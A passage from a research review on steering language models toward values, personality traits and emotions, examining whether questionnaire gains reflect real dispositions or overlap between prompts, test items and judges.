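| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.03 |
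| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.12 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | 1.31 | 0.52 |

The prompted direction was stronger in both formats, but mainly in the ratings. After what it shared with the intrinsic direction was removed, it still produced 54 percent of its original gain on the six-point scale. When the shared part was removed from the intrinsic direction instead, that direction produced only 12 percent of its own original gain. In free text, what remained of each direction was about equally effective. Prompting therefore seems to add something that especially helps the model choose a high rating.

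That addition may be a general tendency to follow instructions. The researchers subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering along their average also made the model follow some instructions unrelated to values, such as using a particular grammatical gender in a translation.

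The prompted direction also depends more on keywords than the intrinsic one. When the model wrote about dilemmas involving achievement, its frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with prompted steering, and "work", "project" and "high" with intrinsic steering. Prompted text was slightly less varied, with a distinct share of two-word sequences of 0.342, compared with 0.362 for intrinsic text. The gap was much larger for the parts unique to each direction, at 0.203 for prompted and 0.402 for intrinsic.

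This is indirect evidence about overlap, because the study didn't vary how closely the prompts resembled the questionnaire. The researchers also chose the layer to steer because it gave the highest scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, then reported gains on the same questionnaire. The absolute gains are probably somewhat too high as a result, though the comparison between prompted and intrinsic steering should be less affected.

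### From risk-taking to value questionnaires

When a prompt contains only a value's definition, these results make it less likely that word copying alone explains a steering gain. Such prompts resemble the risk descriptions, which share a few words with the items but are closer to them in meaning. About two thirds of the descriptions' effect on self-report remained after the removal of item endorsement and the other surface features. The remaining effect could still come from matching by meaning, because a direction may represent similar ideas that none of the twelve controls capture.

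Prompts that repeat items are a different case. The environmental anchor has a Jaccard index of 0.67 with the item it repeats, the same as the DOSPERT texts that Kocielnik and colleagues deliberately built from scored items. It is better compared with the direction for endorsing items, which moved the BFI score more than any description did. Agreement with the item is enough to explain a large gain from an anchor like this.

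The 65 percent figure comes from other questionnaires, a different method of steering and scores based on probabilities, so it would be a mistake to use it as a general discount, for example by counting a 1.5-point gain on a value questionnaire as a gain of about 1 point. Subtracting the average rating, as Schwartz recommends for value questionnaires, doesn't correct for overlap either, because it can't remove a rise that affects only the items resembling the prompt.

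The behavioural result is even harder to generalise to other traits. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which behavioural tests of risk-taking correlated only weakly with questionnaires and with one another. Risk-taking may therefore be a trait for which ratings match choices unusually poorly, in people as well as in models. A prompt about honesty or kindness might affect behaviour more, but only tasks involving those values can show whether it does.

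## Does steering carry over to items and questionnaires the prompt did not draw on?

If steering changes more than a model's response to familiar wording, the effect should carry over to questions that weren't used to write the prompt. Researchers have tested this with new statements about the same trait, values not named in the steering, and questionnaires from other fields. Some of these tests use questions much closer to the prompt than others do.

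### New statements about the same trait

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* tests steering on new statements about extraversion, a small change from the questionnaire behind the steering. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a public 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain every answer in character. They then put each character's explanations in the prompt as a description and had the model answer ten general questions, some as neutral as "What are the primary colors?" A regression found the direction in the model's internal activity that best tracked the characters' extraversion scores. The steering therefore derives indirectly from the questionnaire.

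To test the direction, the researchers showed the model five outgoing and five shy statements and asked it to choose the five that fit best. Half of the statements came from the questionnaire used for the steering and half from another inventory. With the most reliable version of the direction, stronger steering moved the choices in steps from shy statements to outgoing ones.

The number of outgoing statements the model chooses doesn't show whether steering affected the new statements as much as the old ones. The model must also choose five statements, so if it rejects a familiar shy one, it has to choose another, which may be a new statement that the steering did not affect. Having the model rate each statement separately would avoid this problem.

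A more informative check in the same study tested the directions on adjectives the researchers had not used to build them. Those for all five personality traits cleanly separated adjectives that go with a high level of the trait from adjectives that go with a low level, so the directions represent more than the questionnaire's sentences. But detecting a trait in a model's activity is easier than changing the model's answers, so this is only indirect evidence about steering.

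### Other questions from the same survey

A large survey gives researchers more questions to hold out, and real people's answers to compare with the model's. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) started with World Values Survey answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. They turned each answer into a short description, combined each respondent's descriptions into a persona, and had twelve models answer other questions from the survey as that persona. They then averaged over many personas to predict the average answer in each of ten countries and territories.

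For most model-country pairs, these personas predicted the real averages better than a prompt with only the country's name or one with demographic details. The improvement was largest for countries that are probably rare in training data, such as Ghana.

Abels and colleagues say they left the test questions out of the personas, so the model could not look up an answer. The subjects still overlap. The map draws on attitudes to religion, authority, family and politics, and the test questions include religious values, ethical norms and political attitudes. If a persona is described as devout, the model can easily predict its answer to another question about religion. Because the reported error is an average over questions, we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from test questions closely related to the persona's description.

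One comparison is evidence against copied wording as the explanation for the improvement. When the researchers gave the model a respondent's raw survey answers as examples, instead of descriptions based on those answers, it predicted the left-out answers less well. If the improvement had come from the survey's phrasing, or from seeing how the respondent used the scale, the raw answers should have worked better.

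### Values that the steering did not name

Steering one value should also raise its neighbours on Schwartz's circle and lower its opposites. The wave in Rozen and colleagues' results fits this prediction, but it comes from ratings of questionnaire portraits. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction with activation steering and without a rating scale.

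Abootorabi and colleagues took most of their material from a public collection of arguments that annotators had labeled with the values behind them. They turned an argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model then wrote a value-neutral alternative. For each of 20 values, they sampled 200 such pairs and kept a tenth for testing. Steering succeeds if the steered model picks the value-laden answer more often than it did before steering.

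The comparison covers seven ways of building a steering direction. Four difference-based methods use the difference between the model's internal activity on value-laden answers and its activity on neutral ones. Three answer-based methods adjust the direction to make the model prefer the value-laden answer.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of values, they steered toward one value and measured the change in accuracy on the other value's test questions. They subtracted the average effect of each steered value and each tested value, because some directions have stronger effects than others and some values are easier to raise. They then scored how consistently the remaining effect declined with distance around the circle, where 1 means it fell at every step and 0 means there was no trend.

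| Model | Type of method | Gain on the steered value, in percentage points | Decline with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Difference-based | 9.4 to 11.7 | 0.33 to 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Answer-based | 5.5 to 9.6 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Difference-based | 6.6 to 19.9 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer-based | 6.0 to 7.5 | Negative |

On Qwen, most of the methods raised the steered value by similar amounts, but only the difference-based ones moved the other values in roughly the expected order. A researcher who scored only the steered value would have missed this difference. The contrast is harder to interpret on Llama, where three of the four difference-based methods raised the steered value by at least 17 points and no answer-based method raised it by more than 7.5. Stronger steering could explain part of the difference-based methods' better transfer on Llama.

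The subtraction also limits what the study can show about opposing values. Suppose steering toward self-direction raises accuracy on stimulation by 10 points and on conformity by 2, and the average gain over all values is 6. Subtracting the average gives +4 and −4, so conformity appears to fall although it rose. The adjusted figures therefore support only the weaker claim that opposing values gain less than neighbouring ones, not Abootorabi and colleagues' conclusion that steering one value suppresses opposing ones.

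To test whether wording explained the results, they had a model paraphrase every question and answer, then rebuilt the directions. They measured how well the similarity between two directions matched how close their values are on the circle. For the simplest difference-based method on Qwen, the correlation was 0.46 both before and after the paraphrasing, which makes repeated wording an unlikely cause.

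Shared content is a more plausible explanation. The collection's 9,324 arguments yielded about 25,500 examples, so a typical argument appears under two or three values. A direction for one value may therefore come partly from arguments that also express a neighbouring value. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The correlation in the model's unsteered activity also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may be partly responsible.

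These figures come from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the correlation for the same method was only 0.24. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the orderly pattern may be weaker in practice.

### Five other questionnaires

Yehudai and colleagues steered seven models with prompts and scored them on a wider range of material. They first used PVQ-40 to check whether the ten values related to one another as they do in people. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match to the human pattern, the simulated populations scored between 71 and 88, depending on the model and how the researchers mixed the steered models. PVQ-40 is only weakly independent of these prompts, which define the same ten values it measures.

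They then gave the models five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. For each one, they correlated every value with every answer or score across the simulated population, and compared the resulting table of correlations with one from human studies. They measured agreement as the correlation between the two tables, multiplied by 100.

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Relation to Schwartz's values | Average agreement over seven models |
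|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | How often someone did each of 85 things in the past year | Covers the 19 values one by one | 72.5 |
| Paired Charity Game | Whether to keep 15 Israeli shekels or give them away | Comes from a study of values and cooperation | 77.7 |
| Donation causes | How likely someone is to give to nine kinds of cause | Comes from a study of values and giving | 45.2 |
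| Prosocialness Scale | How often someone helps, shares and shows concern | Separate origin | 39.1 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | 60 items about personality | Separate origin | 64.4 |

Only the Everyday Behavior Questionnaire is designed to express Schwartz's values. Each of its 19 groups of behaviours corresponds to one value, so a prompt that defines a value also describes one group of items in general terms. But the result doesn't depend on this questionnaire, since leaving it out lowers the average agreement only from 59.8 to 56.6.

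The personality inventory provides the best evidence of transfer. It comes from a different theory, and a model must get the pattern of 50 correlations roughly right to agree with people. Its content does overlap somewhat with the prompts, since the definitions mention curiosity, self-discipline and being helpful, which are also part of personality. The charity game has the highest agreement but is a weaker test, because it has only one or two outcomes to correlate with the ten values, and the human figures come from 46 business students. A model could do well by linking benevolence and universalism to giving, and power to keeping the money.

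Agreement can also be high when the effects are the wrong size. Suppose three correlations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in people and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a model. The agreement is a perfect 100, although every correlation is three times as large in the model. Steering might inflate correlations like this because each prompt describes someone devoted to a single value.

The researchers also replaced the definition with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had filled in. On the five other questionnaires, where the model could not look up the answers, agreement averaged 41.5, compared with 59.0 for the definition. Results differed between the models, which this average does not show.

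| Model | Definition | Completed PVQ |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 |

In three models, a prompt containing every answer to one questionnaire was of little use for other questionnaires. The remaining four models did nearly as well with it as with the definition, or slightly better, so they must have generalized from the individual answers. Model size doesn't explain the split, since the largest model is among the first three. The largest model's figures need some caution, because Yehudai and colleagues report its average agreement with the definition prompt as 56.4 in this comparison and 68.0 in their main results.

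They also had the steered models answer yes or no to statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality that another language model had written. Prompts for conservation and self-enhancement values led to more agreement with conservative political views than prompts for the opposite values, which matches research on people. Opposing values also produced opposing patterns of answers when the prompt defined the values in full, but less consistently when it only named them.

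### Items chosen by how people answer them

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) chose items for each value according to who agrees with them, rather than writing items to fit the value's definition. They collected 104 real questions that people had asked chatbots, advice columns or online forums, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each. About 46 people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts and completed PVQ-21. A response became an item for a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' scores for that value.

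The resulting items can seem unrelated to the values they measure. One response advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues instead of looking for new connections. Agreement with this advice correlated with both power and achievement, although the advice mentions neither status nor success.

Han and colleagues then steered GPT-4o with prompts that named a value and gave Schwartz's definition. The table shows the changes from the unsteered model, after subtracting the average rating over all items.

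| Value in the prompt | Change in that value | Value that rose most |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.66 | Universalism |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | Security, +1.08 |
| Conformity | +0.38 | Security, +0.45 |
| Tradition | +0.70 | Conformity, +0.75 |
| Security | +0.56 | Self-direction, +0.84 |
| Power | +0.55 | Power |
| Achievement | +0.19 | Self-direction, +0.63 |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | Hedonism |
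| Stimulation | +0.33 | Hedonism, +0.67 |
| Self-direction | +0.48 | Self-direction |

All ten target values rose, so steering does carry over to items that nobody chose for their wording. But the effect is not very specific, because the target rose most in only four cases. In three others, a value close to it on Schwartz's circle rose more, which is compatible with his theory. The theory does not easily explain why the security prompt raised self-direction most, since the two values lie on opposite sides of the circle. Other opposing values changed as expected. For example, the power prompt lowered universalism by 1.10, and the security prompt lowered stimulation by 0.67.

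Having any persona at all seems to lower GPT-4o's benevolence score and raise its security score. Han and colleagues also gave the model 25 demographic personas that each state a single fact, such as being male or having a master's degree. Every one lowered benevolence, by 0.45 on average, and raised security, by 0.33 on average. This suggests another explanation for the benevolence result, which they attribute to GPT-4o lacking a deep understanding of that value.

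Compared with these personas instead of the unsteered model, the benevolence prompt raised benevolence by about 0.56 and security by about 0.75. Security still rose more, but the gain in benevolence, the target value, is no longer negligible. A steering gain measured from an unsteered model therefore includes the effect of giving the model a persona, which may add to the effect of the value or hide it.

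Noise in the item selection may also have made the results less clear. With 46 raters, a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction arises by chance about 4 percent of the time. There are 5,200 combinations of response and value, so roughly 220 would reach that level even if none were truly related, and the researchers found 549.

In an earlier attempt to build the items, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write responses that expressed a particular value, using its definition. Only 9 of the 80 responses correlated with the intended value in people. The response meant to express power told a lonely person to establish connections with influential circles and improve their social standing. This fits the definition well, but people who valued power did not especially identify with it. A model could therefore do well on items written from a definition and still predict poorly what people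 with that value think.

### Does a measured effect survive a change of wording?

The steering prompt can also change while the questions stay the same. If a persona's effect depends on the prompt's exact phrasing, a gain measured with one version may not apply to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 attributes, including values, demographic details and habits. They changed one at a time and measured how far this shifted a model's preference between two answers.

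They used 181 questions to learn how these shifts differ between the base and trained versions of a model, then tested what they had learned on a separate set of 45 newly written questions. For every new question, they first measured the persona's effect in the base model and predicted only how training would change it. The test therefore didn't measure whether a persona's effect on one question predicts its effect on another.

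Zhou and colleagues' results on rewording are more relevant to steering. They used two prompt templates to learn a pattern of how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then changed the wording of the prompt. In all six pairs of models tested, a pattern learned from the new wording predicted answers better than the old pattern, even after they adjusted the old pattern's overall strength. When they changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old pattern often remained useful.

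The old and new patterns had correlations between 0.97 and 0.99, but most of this similarity came from the average change that all attributes shared. With that average removed, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.63. Two prompts can therefore appear to have the same effect because both make a model respond more strongly in general, even though they differ in which attributes matter most.

A strong response to a persona is also not always accurate. When Zhou and colleagues compared models with human survey answers, the trained version always responded more strongly than the base version but sometimes matched people less well. Adjusting the randomness of the output mostly removed this disadvantage, though the models still put some groups in the wrong order. All these experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

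### Held out from the prompt, but not from training

The contamination study of 21 models found that they could recall published items and aim for a particular score. This memory could produce a steering gain even if the prompt and item don't overlap. A model that remembers PVQ-57 may know that the item about being wealthy counts toward power. If the prompt names power, the model can choose the answer that raises the power score without considering what a powerful person would want. Subtracting the unsteered score removes only the effects of memory that are the same in both runs. This effect remains because the model uses the scoring rule only when the prompt names a value.

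A model may also have memorized research findings. The human correlations that Yehudai and colleagues use for comparison come from earlier studies, including one from 2002 on values and the Big Five. A model trained on those studies could reproduce the pattern because it memorized the result. Abels and colleagues similarly warn that the Inglehart–Welzel framework is well studied, so models may recover its cultural associations more easily than those of less documented subjects.

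The tests differ in how much a model could have learned about them beforehand.

| Test | Were the items public? | Was the scoring rule or expected result public? |
|---|---|---|
| Two personality inventories in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* | Yes | Yes |
| PVQ-40 and the five questionnaires in Yehudai and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Survey questions in Abels and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as published survey data |
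| Arguments in Abootorabi and colleagues | The arguments were, but not the neutral answers | Yes, as value labels |
| Responses in Han and colleagues | Some of the questions were, but not the responses | No |
| The 45 test questions in Zhou and colleagues | No | No |

Memorization is less likely to explain Han and colleagues' results than those of the other tests of value steering. The researchers collected new ratings from people to decide which response measures which value, so GPT-4o could not have learned the scoring rule from an older publication. It could still have used what it had learned about Schwartz's theory in general. The researchers have since published the items and their correlations, so later models may learn the scoring rule from their training data.

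## Does steering show in what the model writes and does?

If a steering prompt gives a model a real disposition, its decisions and free text should change along with its questionnaire ratings. But scoring the text can reintroduce the overlap between the prompt and the measure.

### Stated values and chosen actions

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, Lekkerkerker (2026) tested whether moral profiles bring a model's choices closer to the values it states. Each of the 616 scenarios combines one of 56 values from Schwartz's work, such as equality or politeness, with one of 11 topics, such as family or religion. Each scenario has two questions. One asks how far the model agrees with the value in that situation, on a six-point scale. The other offers six actions, three that fit the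 value and three that go against it.

The steering prompt labels each of six moral foundations (the five on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, plus liberty) as HIGH or LOW and lists up to ten typical words for it. Using every combination of labels gives 64 profiles. The three models are very small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Contradictions without a profile, of 616 | Profiles that reduced contradictions, of 64 | Profiles that reduced the average gap, of 64 |
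|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 199 | 13 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 480 | 45 | 39 |

A contradiction means agreeing with a value and choosing an action against it, or the reverse. The gap is the distance between the two answers on the six-point scale. Most profiles narrowed the gap for Llama, but few reduced its contradictions. For Gemma, only the profile with care HIGH and everything else LOW narrowed the gap.

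Qwen appears to be the most steerable model on contradictions mostly because it disagreed by default. The published counts and scores imply that, without a profile, it disagreed with the value in about 600 of the 616 scenarios but chose an action against the value in only about 125. Any profile that made it agree more often would therefore remove contradictions, regardless of the profile's content.

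The prompts also share words with the questions. The words for fairness include "equal" and "justice", those for liberty include "free", and the 56 values include equality, social justice and freedom. Lekkerkerker reports that answers about freedom and authority followed the matching labels, as word matching would predict. But the model disagreed with equality only when both care and fairness were LOW, and a HIGH care label was enough to produce agreement. The words for care include "compassion" and "peace" but nothing about equality, so the model must have connected care with equality.

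### A smaller gap without different behaviour

Both measures compare two answers given under the same profile, so they can improve when only the stated value changes. Suppose a model strongly agrees with protecting the environment but chooses a mildly green action. If a persona makes it agree only mildly, the gap closes even though the action hasn't changed.

This may explain the best results in *Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026), a companion thesis that uses larger and newer models. Its personas are lists of ten attitudes from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity and trust in other people. Four personas are moderate, four are extreme, and four mix beliefs from opposite ends of the survey's cultural map, such as believing in God and supporting abortion. The table shows the average distance between the stated value and the chosen action, on a scale from 0 to 2.

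| Model | No persona | Moderate | Extreme | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.673 | 0.493 | 0.657 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.642 | 0.424 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.650 | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.572 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.564 | 0.438 | 0.546 | 0.647 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.642 | 0.379 | 0.491 | 0.563 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.629 | 0.400 | 0.531 | 0.590 |

In every model, the distance between stated values and actions was smallest with moderate personas. Without a persona, the models strongly agreed with the value in 35.8 percent of cases, while their most common action was only mildly in line with it. A moderate persona moves the stated value toward the middle, where many of the actions already were. This doesn't always put the two answers on the same side, and on a score that measures whether they are, Gemma 4 31B did 0.054 worse with moderate personas than with none.

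The extreme personas are better evidence because they state their values strongly, so the gap can't shrink through those values becoming lukewarm. With them, Qwen 3.6 27B's score for choosing the same side rose by 0.115, to 0.803. This increase could still come from the stated values moving toward the actions, and Lakerveld doesn't report how much each persona changed the actions alone. Lakerveld tried two ways of writing the personas and kept the one that reduced the gap more, so the reported reductions may be slightly too large.

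The models did worst with the mixed personas, and GPT-OSS 20B had a wider gap with them than with no persona. This is hard to explain if the models simply matched each question to the relevant line of the persona, because then it wouldn't matter whether those lines usually go together in people. The models probably use one attitude to guess others, which fails when a persona combines attitudes that rarely go together.

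### Unsteered models and people have a gap too

A model's stated values can differ from its actions even without a steering prompt. Both theses adapt their method from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025). According to Lekkerkerker's summary, that study found contradictions in 20 to 30 percent of cases in larger models, which rejected social power in their stated values but chose actions that endorsed it.

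Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found a similar gap in written advice. They built a set of 4,941 requests for advice and removed any explicit mention of values. For each request, the model first stated which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice, and a judging model identified the values in it. On a scale where 1 means the stated values always match those in the advice, GPT-4o scored 0.451, while random answers would score about 0.30.

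Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering lowered its score to 0.422. Scores also fell for two of the three other models, while Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. Nobody had assigned these models a value profile, so overlap between a steering prompt and a questionnaire can't have caused the gap.

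People also fail to act on their values. Lakerveld gives the examples of someone who cares deeply about the climate but flies on holiday, and someone who wants to be healthy but keeps smoking. A defender of steering can therefore argue that a model is behaving like a person when its choices shift less than its ratings. If the model is a stand-in for survey respondents, having no gap between ratings and choices would be a fault.

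A gap alone doesn't prove word matching, but some of the usual human reasons for a gap don't apply here. A model that picks an action from a list doesn't have to pay for the more expensive train ticket or overcome a craving. Values can still conflict, since a scenario can require a choice between protecting the environment and visiting family, and the model may reasonably put family first.

Even if values are only weakly linked to actions, steering that creates a tendency should move choices in the intended direction, though perhaps less than it moves ratings. In the risk-taking experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, however, descriptions of a person moved choices no more than random steering did. To find out whether the gap between ratings and choices is as large in models as in people, researchers would need to give people the same scenarios. Yehudai and colleagues compare steered models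 with human data, but their behaviour questionnaires rely on self-report.

Training doesn't reliably connect words and actions either. Lekkerkerker cites Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that training models on either their stated views or their actions had weak, unpredictable effects on the other. Training is a stronger intervention than a prompt because it changes the model itself, so this weak transfer suggests that a prompt that changes a model's ratings may not change its actions.

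### The same steering in ratings and in writing

The best direct comparison of self-report and writing is in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), which steered models toward emotions such as anger, joy and guilt. In the self-report test, the model chose its current emotion from a list. In the writing tests, it described its feelings, made up a personal memory, or completed an ambiguous situation, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the text. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

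| Steering method | Chose the target emotion from a list | Writing showed the target emotion | Fluency, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions only | 100% | 74.6% | 4.9 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 100% | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Activation steering in two middle layers | 98.6% | 74.5% | 4.3 |
| Activation steering in all layers | 1.7% | 72.7% | 4.5 |
| Stronger steering in all layers | 33.8% | 92.4% | 2.4 |

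Every kind of prompt scored 100 percent on self-report, so this test couldn't distinguish a good prompt from a mediocre one. The writing tests did show a difference, with the target emotion appearing more often in the text when examples were added to the prompt.

The fourth row has the opposite pattern. The model's writing showed the emotion in nearly three quarters of cases, but the model almost never chose that emotion from the list. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that steering every layer disrupts even simple tasks, so the model may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format. Still, a low self-report score doesn't mean the steering failed to affect the writing.

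Matching can easily explain the perfect self-report scores, since a model told to be angry only has to find "anger" in a list. Writing an angry memory takes more than that. But steering values may be harder than steering emotions, because emotions can show in the tone of almost any sentence, while values mostly show in what a text recommends. One of the three writing tasks also asks the model how it feels, so it is a self-report in free text.

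### Values in everyday dialogue

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested value steering in ordinary conversations by having Wizard-Vicuna-13B, an older open model without safety training, write the next turn of 1,000 short dialogues. The neutral prompt asked for a short response. The steering prompt added "that aligns with the value", followed by one of Schwartz's ten values. A smaller language model trained to detect values checked the text before and after.

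Their score goes up when a response adds or keeps the target value, down when it loses the value, and down by less when the value is absent both before and after. The average over the ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83, out of a maximum of 1. The raw counts are easier to interpret. The detector found the target value in 55 percent of cases with the neutral prompt and 82 percent with the steering prompt. Self-direction rose most, from 37 to 84 percent, and conformity least, from 41 to 51 percent.

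This is a large effect for a prompt that contains only a value's name. Names had little consistent influence on questionnaire answers in the study by Moore and colleagues. But here, unlike on a questionnaire, the model can choose what to write about, so it can bring up the value even when the conversation doesn't call for it.

The detector makes the result less certain. On test data, it scored 0.66 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and only about 0.5 for self-direction, the value with the largest gain. It also found universalism, a concern for all people and nature, in 79 percent of the neutral responses, which seems high for everyday conversation. The steering score counts only the target value, so a model that wrote more value-laden text in general would appear to succeed at every value.

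The steered model could also pass the detector by repeating the value's name. The detector receives a text and the name of a value, and judges whether they fit. The steered model is given the same name, and its prompt doesn't tell it to avoid the word. A response such as "achievement is important" could therefore count as a success without containing any advice that an ambitious person would find useful.

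### When the scorer has the same definitions

These studies don't use a questionnaire, but the steering prompt can still overlap with the scoring prompt. If both prompts contain the same definition of a value, the steered model may repeat part of that definition in its response. The judging model can then find a close match even if the advice is what the model would have given without steering.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh use this arrangement. Their steering prompt names and defines the values chosen for each user, and their judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives concise definitions of all 19 values and rates each one from 1 to 6. As precautions, they told the steered model not to state the value names and told the judge that "A concept name can never increase the score by itself." Under the judge's instructions, the phrase "this supports benevolence" should earn nothing unless the response recommends caring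 for or helping specific people.

The first precaution didn't always work. In one example, someone must choose between taking a six-month photography or writing residency and helping elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins.

The model was given the user's full profile and told not to name the values, but it still wrote "Considering your strong emphasis on achievement, self-direction, and power resources" before recommending a residency that would fund a series on street vendors.

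The judge's rule covers names and close variants, but not phrases from a definition. Schwartz defines achievement as personal success through demonstrating competence, and the most strongly steered model told the same user that the residency was a chance to "demonstrate significant competence". A judge could follow the rule and still give credit for that phrase. The recommendation also changed, since the unsteered model had recommended staying home.

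The overall results suggest that echoing isn't the whole explanation. The table shows how closely the ranking of values in the advice, as rated by the judge, matched the user's own, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Method, with Llama 3.1 8B | Value names and definitions in the prompt | Match with the user's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | None | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | None | 0.133 |
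| Full value profile | All 19 values | 0.292 |
| Selected values | A few relevant values | 0.372 |
| Activation steering | None | 0.336 |
| Extra training for each value | None | 0.377 |
| Extra training and selected values | A few relevant values | 0.522 |

Activation steering and extra training did about as well as the prompt with selected values, although neither method put definitions in the prompt for the model to repeat. But the researchers used language models to write and label the training examples by value, so some of the definitions' wording may have ended up in the examples. On Qwen3 8B, however, the prompt reached 0.541, compared with 0.343 for activation steering and 0.249 for extra training, so repeating the prompt could explain more of the gain on that model.

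Another comparison counts against the idea that the model simply repeats its prompt. The prompt with selected values also names and defines values that matter little to the user, and tells the model to give them lower priority. Removing these values reduced the match from 0.363 to 0.295. If the model had repeated whatever was in its prompt and the judge had rewarded the repetition, removing them would have lowered their scores and improved the match. The model must have used the difference between the two lists, at least in how it wrote the advice.

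### Do people see the same change?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked 51 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, the values in advice from the unsteered model and from the model prompted with selected values. Ratings of the target values were 4.44 without steering and 4.62 with it, while ratings of other values hardly changed. The effect is small, and the statistical evidence for it is modest (p = 0.031).

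The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with the participants' ratings, slightly higher for steered responses (0.51) than for unsteered ones (0.44). If echoed wording had fooled the judge but not the participants, agreement should have been lower for the steered responses. Echoes could have influenced both, though, because the participants also saw the name and a short definition of each value they rated.

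Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test the rule about names separately, either by scoring the same responses with and without it or by adding value names to a response while leaving its recommendation unchanged. The rule is sensible, but it is unclear how much it changes the scores.

Rakshit and colleagues adjusted their judge to agree with people by comparing its labels with those of human annotators and rewriting the value definitions where the two differed. For example, the revised definition of benevolence excludes general kindness and requires that the welfare of someone close be a central reason for the advice. Self-direction no longer applies just because someone makes a choice. The judge should also count a value only if removing it would change the recommendation, which is a stricter condition than ignoring the value's name.

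After these changes, the judge's agreement with people was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people labelling independently reached about 0.81. The paper gives the sample size for the 0.62 as 240 texts in one place and 160 in another. More importantly, the texts came from models without an assigned value profile, so the 0.62 doesn't show how well the judge labels texts from models that had one.

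The judge's instructions also undermine the stricter condition. One worked example tells the judge to label the sentence "We must respect traditions and maintain social order" as tradition and security. The sentence practically names tradition and recommends nothing specific. A judge that follows this example might reward the kind of general statement that Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule is meant to exclude.

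Rakshit and colleagues then used the same judge to improve the advice. Their system compares a response with the values the model stated, rewrites it to correct any differences, and keeps the new version if the judge scores it at least as high. The same judging procedure produces the final score, so the system can succeed by learning what the judge rewards. They acknowledge this, and they added a blind comparison in which people saw the target values and chose which of two responses fitted them better.

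| Version of GPT-4o's advice | Judge's score | People's preference over the original, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.451 | |
| Up to one rewrite | 0.539 | 68.0% |
| Up to two rewrites | 0.577 | 65.2% |

People preferred the rewritten advice to the original, so the judge's score reflected at least partly something that readers could also see. Allowing a second rewrite raised the score further, but people preferred the result slightly less often, a drop that could be chance with only 60 scenarios. The second rewrite may still have raised the score partly by fitting the advice to the judge. People had just read the target values, so they too could have seen a response as a better fit because it mentioned those values by name.

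## How can a study avoid the circularity?

A steering prompt and a test of the same value will always resemble each other somewhat. A researcher can keep the two texts as independent as possible, measure the remaining resemblance, and compare the steering gain with the gain that resemblance alone could produce. Much of this work comes before the first scoring run.

### Writing the prompt

The researcher first writes down a target profile of which values should rise, fall or stay about the same. For a profile of someone devoted to nature, the researcher might predict a rise in universalism, a fall in power and little change in stimulation. Because the prediction is recorded in advance, nobody can later claim that an unexpected pattern of scores was the aim.

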